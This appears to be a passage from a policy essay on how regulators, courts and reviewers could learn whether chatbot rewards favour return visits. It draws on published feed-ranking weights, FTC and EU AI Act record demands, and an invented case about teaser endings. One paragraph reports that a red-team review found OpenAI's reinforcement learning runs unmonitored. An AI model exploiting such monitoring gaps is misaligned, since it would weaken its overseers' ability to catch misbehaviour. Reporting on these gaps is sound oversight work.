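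TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* summarizes TikTok's priorities as retention and time spent. Only viewing time has a term in the published equation. TikTok may have pursued retention through the other terms, or the full equation may have included it directly. One authentic document was enough to prove how TikTok used viewing time, but not what role retention played.

The Facebook documents contained both a numerical weight and the company's reason for it. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that from 2017 the ranking algorithm counted an emoji reaction as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would indicate. Staff working on the platform's integrity objected that this amplified anger, and managers had a mixed record of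 responding.

All five new reactions had the same weight, but the headline gave many readers the impression that Facebook had singled out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* therefore proposed a headline about "new emojis" in general. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry", so "Love" added 25 to 30 times as many points across the site. Even so, angry reactions dominated many pages, according to Nieman Lab, and could have affected which posts people saw there. Facebook later reduced the weight of "Angry" to zero.

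Twitter, now X, went further and published much of its ranking code in March 2023. A tweet's score was again a sum of predictions, each multiplied by a weight. The figures below come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, and *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, by Landian News.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| The user watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
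| The user likes the tweet | 0.5 |
| The user clicks through to a profile | 12 |
| The user replies | 13.5 |
| The user replies and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| The user gives negative feedback | −74 |
| The user reports the tweet | −369 |

With these weights, a 0.1 percent chance of a report lowers a tweet's score by 0.369 points, which is more than the score gains from a 70 percent chance of a like.

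Experienced readers disagreed about what Twitter's published code showed. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* put the value of a reply at 27 retweets, but the correct figure is 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets, because a like was worth half a retweet. Social Media Today passed on one reader's list that gave likes a boost of 30 and replies a boost of 1, almost the opposite of the figures in the table. That list probably described a different part of the system. An investigator who obtains a company's code would need somebody who works there to explain which parts were running and when.

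Twitter also withheld its training data and the weights inside its prediction models. Outsiders knew how much a likely reply counted toward a tweet's ranking, but they couldn't reproduce the models' predictions of which tweets people would reply to.

### Why a chatbot's reward is harder to read

A feed's ranking formula runs while people use the app. If an engineer halves the weight on replies, different tweets move to the top, and anyone with the predictions can work out which ones. A chatbot's reward is used during training but is not part of the finished model, where none of the billions of numbers corresponds to return visits.

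Two companies could give a reward the same weight and still end up with very different chatbots, because the result also depends on β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose a reward for return visits scores answers that end with a teaser 0.1 higher than answers that don't, and the model starts out adding teasers to 10 percent of its answers. By the formula given earlier for flattery, the model ends up adding teasers to 23 percent of its answers if β is 0.1, and to 94 percent if β is 0.02.

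A feed's predictions also refer to named events, such as a reply or a report, whereas a reward model may have picked up patterns from its data that nobody named, like the link between hearts and the word "bye" at Meta. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argues that two recommendation models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. If that also holds for reward models, a configuration file would explain little unless it came with the label definition and a sample of the examples.

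### Lawsuits and US regulators

Plaintiffs can ask for any of these records in discovery. A request for all documents about "engagement" might produce a huge number of marketing emails, but a request for the reward configurations, label definitions and test results behind one named version of ChatGPT would be much harder to answer with irrelevant material. As usual in discovery, only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts would see most of the files, and any that became exhibits might be partly blacked out. The 42 states investigating can demand the same records.

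The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already asked for some of these records. In September 2025, it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* explains that such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a specific case.

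The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* covers "companion" products, but the definition includes software that offers advice or entertainment in humanlike conversation, so it probably takes in ChatGPT. A company official has to swear to the answers. Several questions match the roles in the table above:

- On company targets, the FTC asks for plans to increase the frequency or duration of chats, and for any link the company has drawn between engagement and revenue.
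- On selection, it asks for research into anything that affects how often, how long or how much people use the product. The order counts A/B tests as research and sets no time limit on this question.
- On release gates, it asks for the company's standards for deployment, the main metrics and thresholds it used to judge a version against them, and the job titles of the people who approved the release.
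- On training, it asks how the company trained and fine-tuned its models and for what uses.

The training question is the weakest of these because the FTC doesn't mention reward signals, their weights or the labels behind them, so a company could answer with a general account of post-training. For most questions, the FTC requires only documents "sufficient to show" that the answer is right, which gives the company some choice over what to send. But it demands all documents, including Slack messages, on concerns that employees raised about harmful effects. That demand should cover OpenAI's Slack channel on sycophancy.

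Only FTC staff will see the answers in full. The agency reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or without names, and it must normally give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential. Readers of the eventual study might therefore learn that some companies chose versions by return rate, but not which ones. Such studies usually take about five years, though in an interview with MLex (2026) that June, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that data was arriving and that he expected to publish "sometime next year".

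The FTC has a separate investigation that could lead to a lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each and planned to make top executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The requests mainly concern security incidents and safeguards, and neither outlet mentions training rewards. But the FTC also wants marketing materials. If it suspected a company of deceiving people by saying it did not try to hold their attention, it would have reason to request the training records that could test the claim.

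### The European Union's documentation duty

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a direct answer to the central question. Under its Annex XI, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must document "what the model is designed to optimise for", along with their key design choices, the reasons for them and the origin of the training data.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which companies can use to meet this duty, recommends only 400 words for the whole training process and another 200 for the reasoning behind it. Its sample answer describes a model that learned from "a dataset of human preferences", partly to make it more useful. A company could write that sentence whether the preferences came from paid annotators or from millions of ChatGPT users choosing between two answers. A company that rewarded its model for return visits could not honestly call those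 visits preferences, but if it regarded them as a sign of usefulness, it might write that it had optimized the model to be useful.

Other parts of the form could reveal more. Companies must tick a box if they trained on user data, but the box doesn't show whether they based a reward on users' behaviour or did ordinary training on conversations. They must also explain how they selected and annotated their data, with a recommended length of 300 words. If the labels came from users' return visits, a careful answer would include that. The form has no item for A/B tests between finished versions or for commercial conditions on a release.

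The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, sees the description of training only if it asks, and national authorities have to request it through the AI Office. Businesses that build products on a model can see whether the company used user data, but they don't get the account of what training optimized. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) encourages companies that sign it to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require publication.

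Two provisions of the code would help a determined regulator. Companies must keep superseded versions of the documentation until ten years after a model goes on the market, so a later rewrite would not erase an earlier answer. The AI Office can also request additional information that it needs for its work, which could include the reward configuration. The office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for those already on the market, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

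### Outside reviewers with internal access

A company can also let outsiders review its internal systems and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has done two such reviews in 2026. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found that nobody was monitoring the company's reinforcement learning runs when the review began. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

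Neither review concerned engagement, but a reviewer with similar access could examine rewards. A company could keep its reward formula secret and still let the reviewer state that return visits had a weight of zero in every run behind a given model. That statement would be most credible if the reviewer had chosen which runs to inspect, read the label definitions and kept the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion. If the company chose the runs, it might leave out those for an earlier model whose replies had gone into the training data.

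A reviewer's notes may also reach more people than the company intended. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation extends to METR, and Curi writes that demands to outside AI organizations will follow. That gives regulators another way to get the evidence, but it may make companies more careful about what they show reviewers.

### An invented update with three explanations

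Suppose the invented company, whose management wants a daily return rate of 45 percent, releases another update. Users soon notice that the chatbot ends about one answer in five with a teaser, such as an offer to reveal the mistake most people make with roses. A critic says the company trained the chatbot to bring people back. A former employee says managers picked the version with the highest return rate. The company says the teasers came accidentally from some example conversations.

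A regulator asks for the records. The first to arrive is the planning paper with the 45 percent target, which fits all three explanations.

The reward configuration weights correctness at 0.6, safety at 0.3 and "satisfaction" at 0.1. Under the label definition, a reply counted as satisfying if the user came back within 24 hours and had not given a thumbs-down. So the critic is right that the company rewarded return visits. If this file leaked on its own, newspapers could report it accurately and most readers would assume it explained the teasers.

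At the regulator's request, the company repeats the training three times with the satisfaction reward and three times without. The share of answers with teasers is 21, 22 and 24 percent with the reward, and 20, 22 and 23 percent without it. The averages differ by less than a percentage point, well within the variation between identical runs. When the company instead removes 3,000 example conversations from the fine-tuning data, the share drops to 5 percent. The data lineage records show that staff had copied those conversations from an old quiz feature because they were well written.

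The company was therefore telling the truth about where the teasers came from. But the experiment registry lists four candidates for the update, all trained with the same rewards, and only one had learned from the quiz conversations. Before the test, staff had entered users' preference as the primary metric. Users preferred a candidate without the teasers to the teaser version in 53 percent of head-to-head choices. The teaser version had a daily return rate 0.6 points higher, a gap of almost four standard errors with 200,000 users in each group. According to the minutes, managers chose the teaser version "in view of the year-end target".

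Managers reversed their decision because of the return rate. Had they ignored it, they would have released the other candidate, and the public would never have seen the teasers. The former employee's explanation covers why managers released this candidate, and the company's covers why it had the habit of writing teasers. Removing the satisfaction reward to placate the critic would not stop the teasers.

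The regulator's conclusion depends heavily on the minutes. If a company lawyer had attended the meeting and the company had withheld the minutes as privileged, the regulator would know that managers had overruled their own primary metric but would have to infer why.
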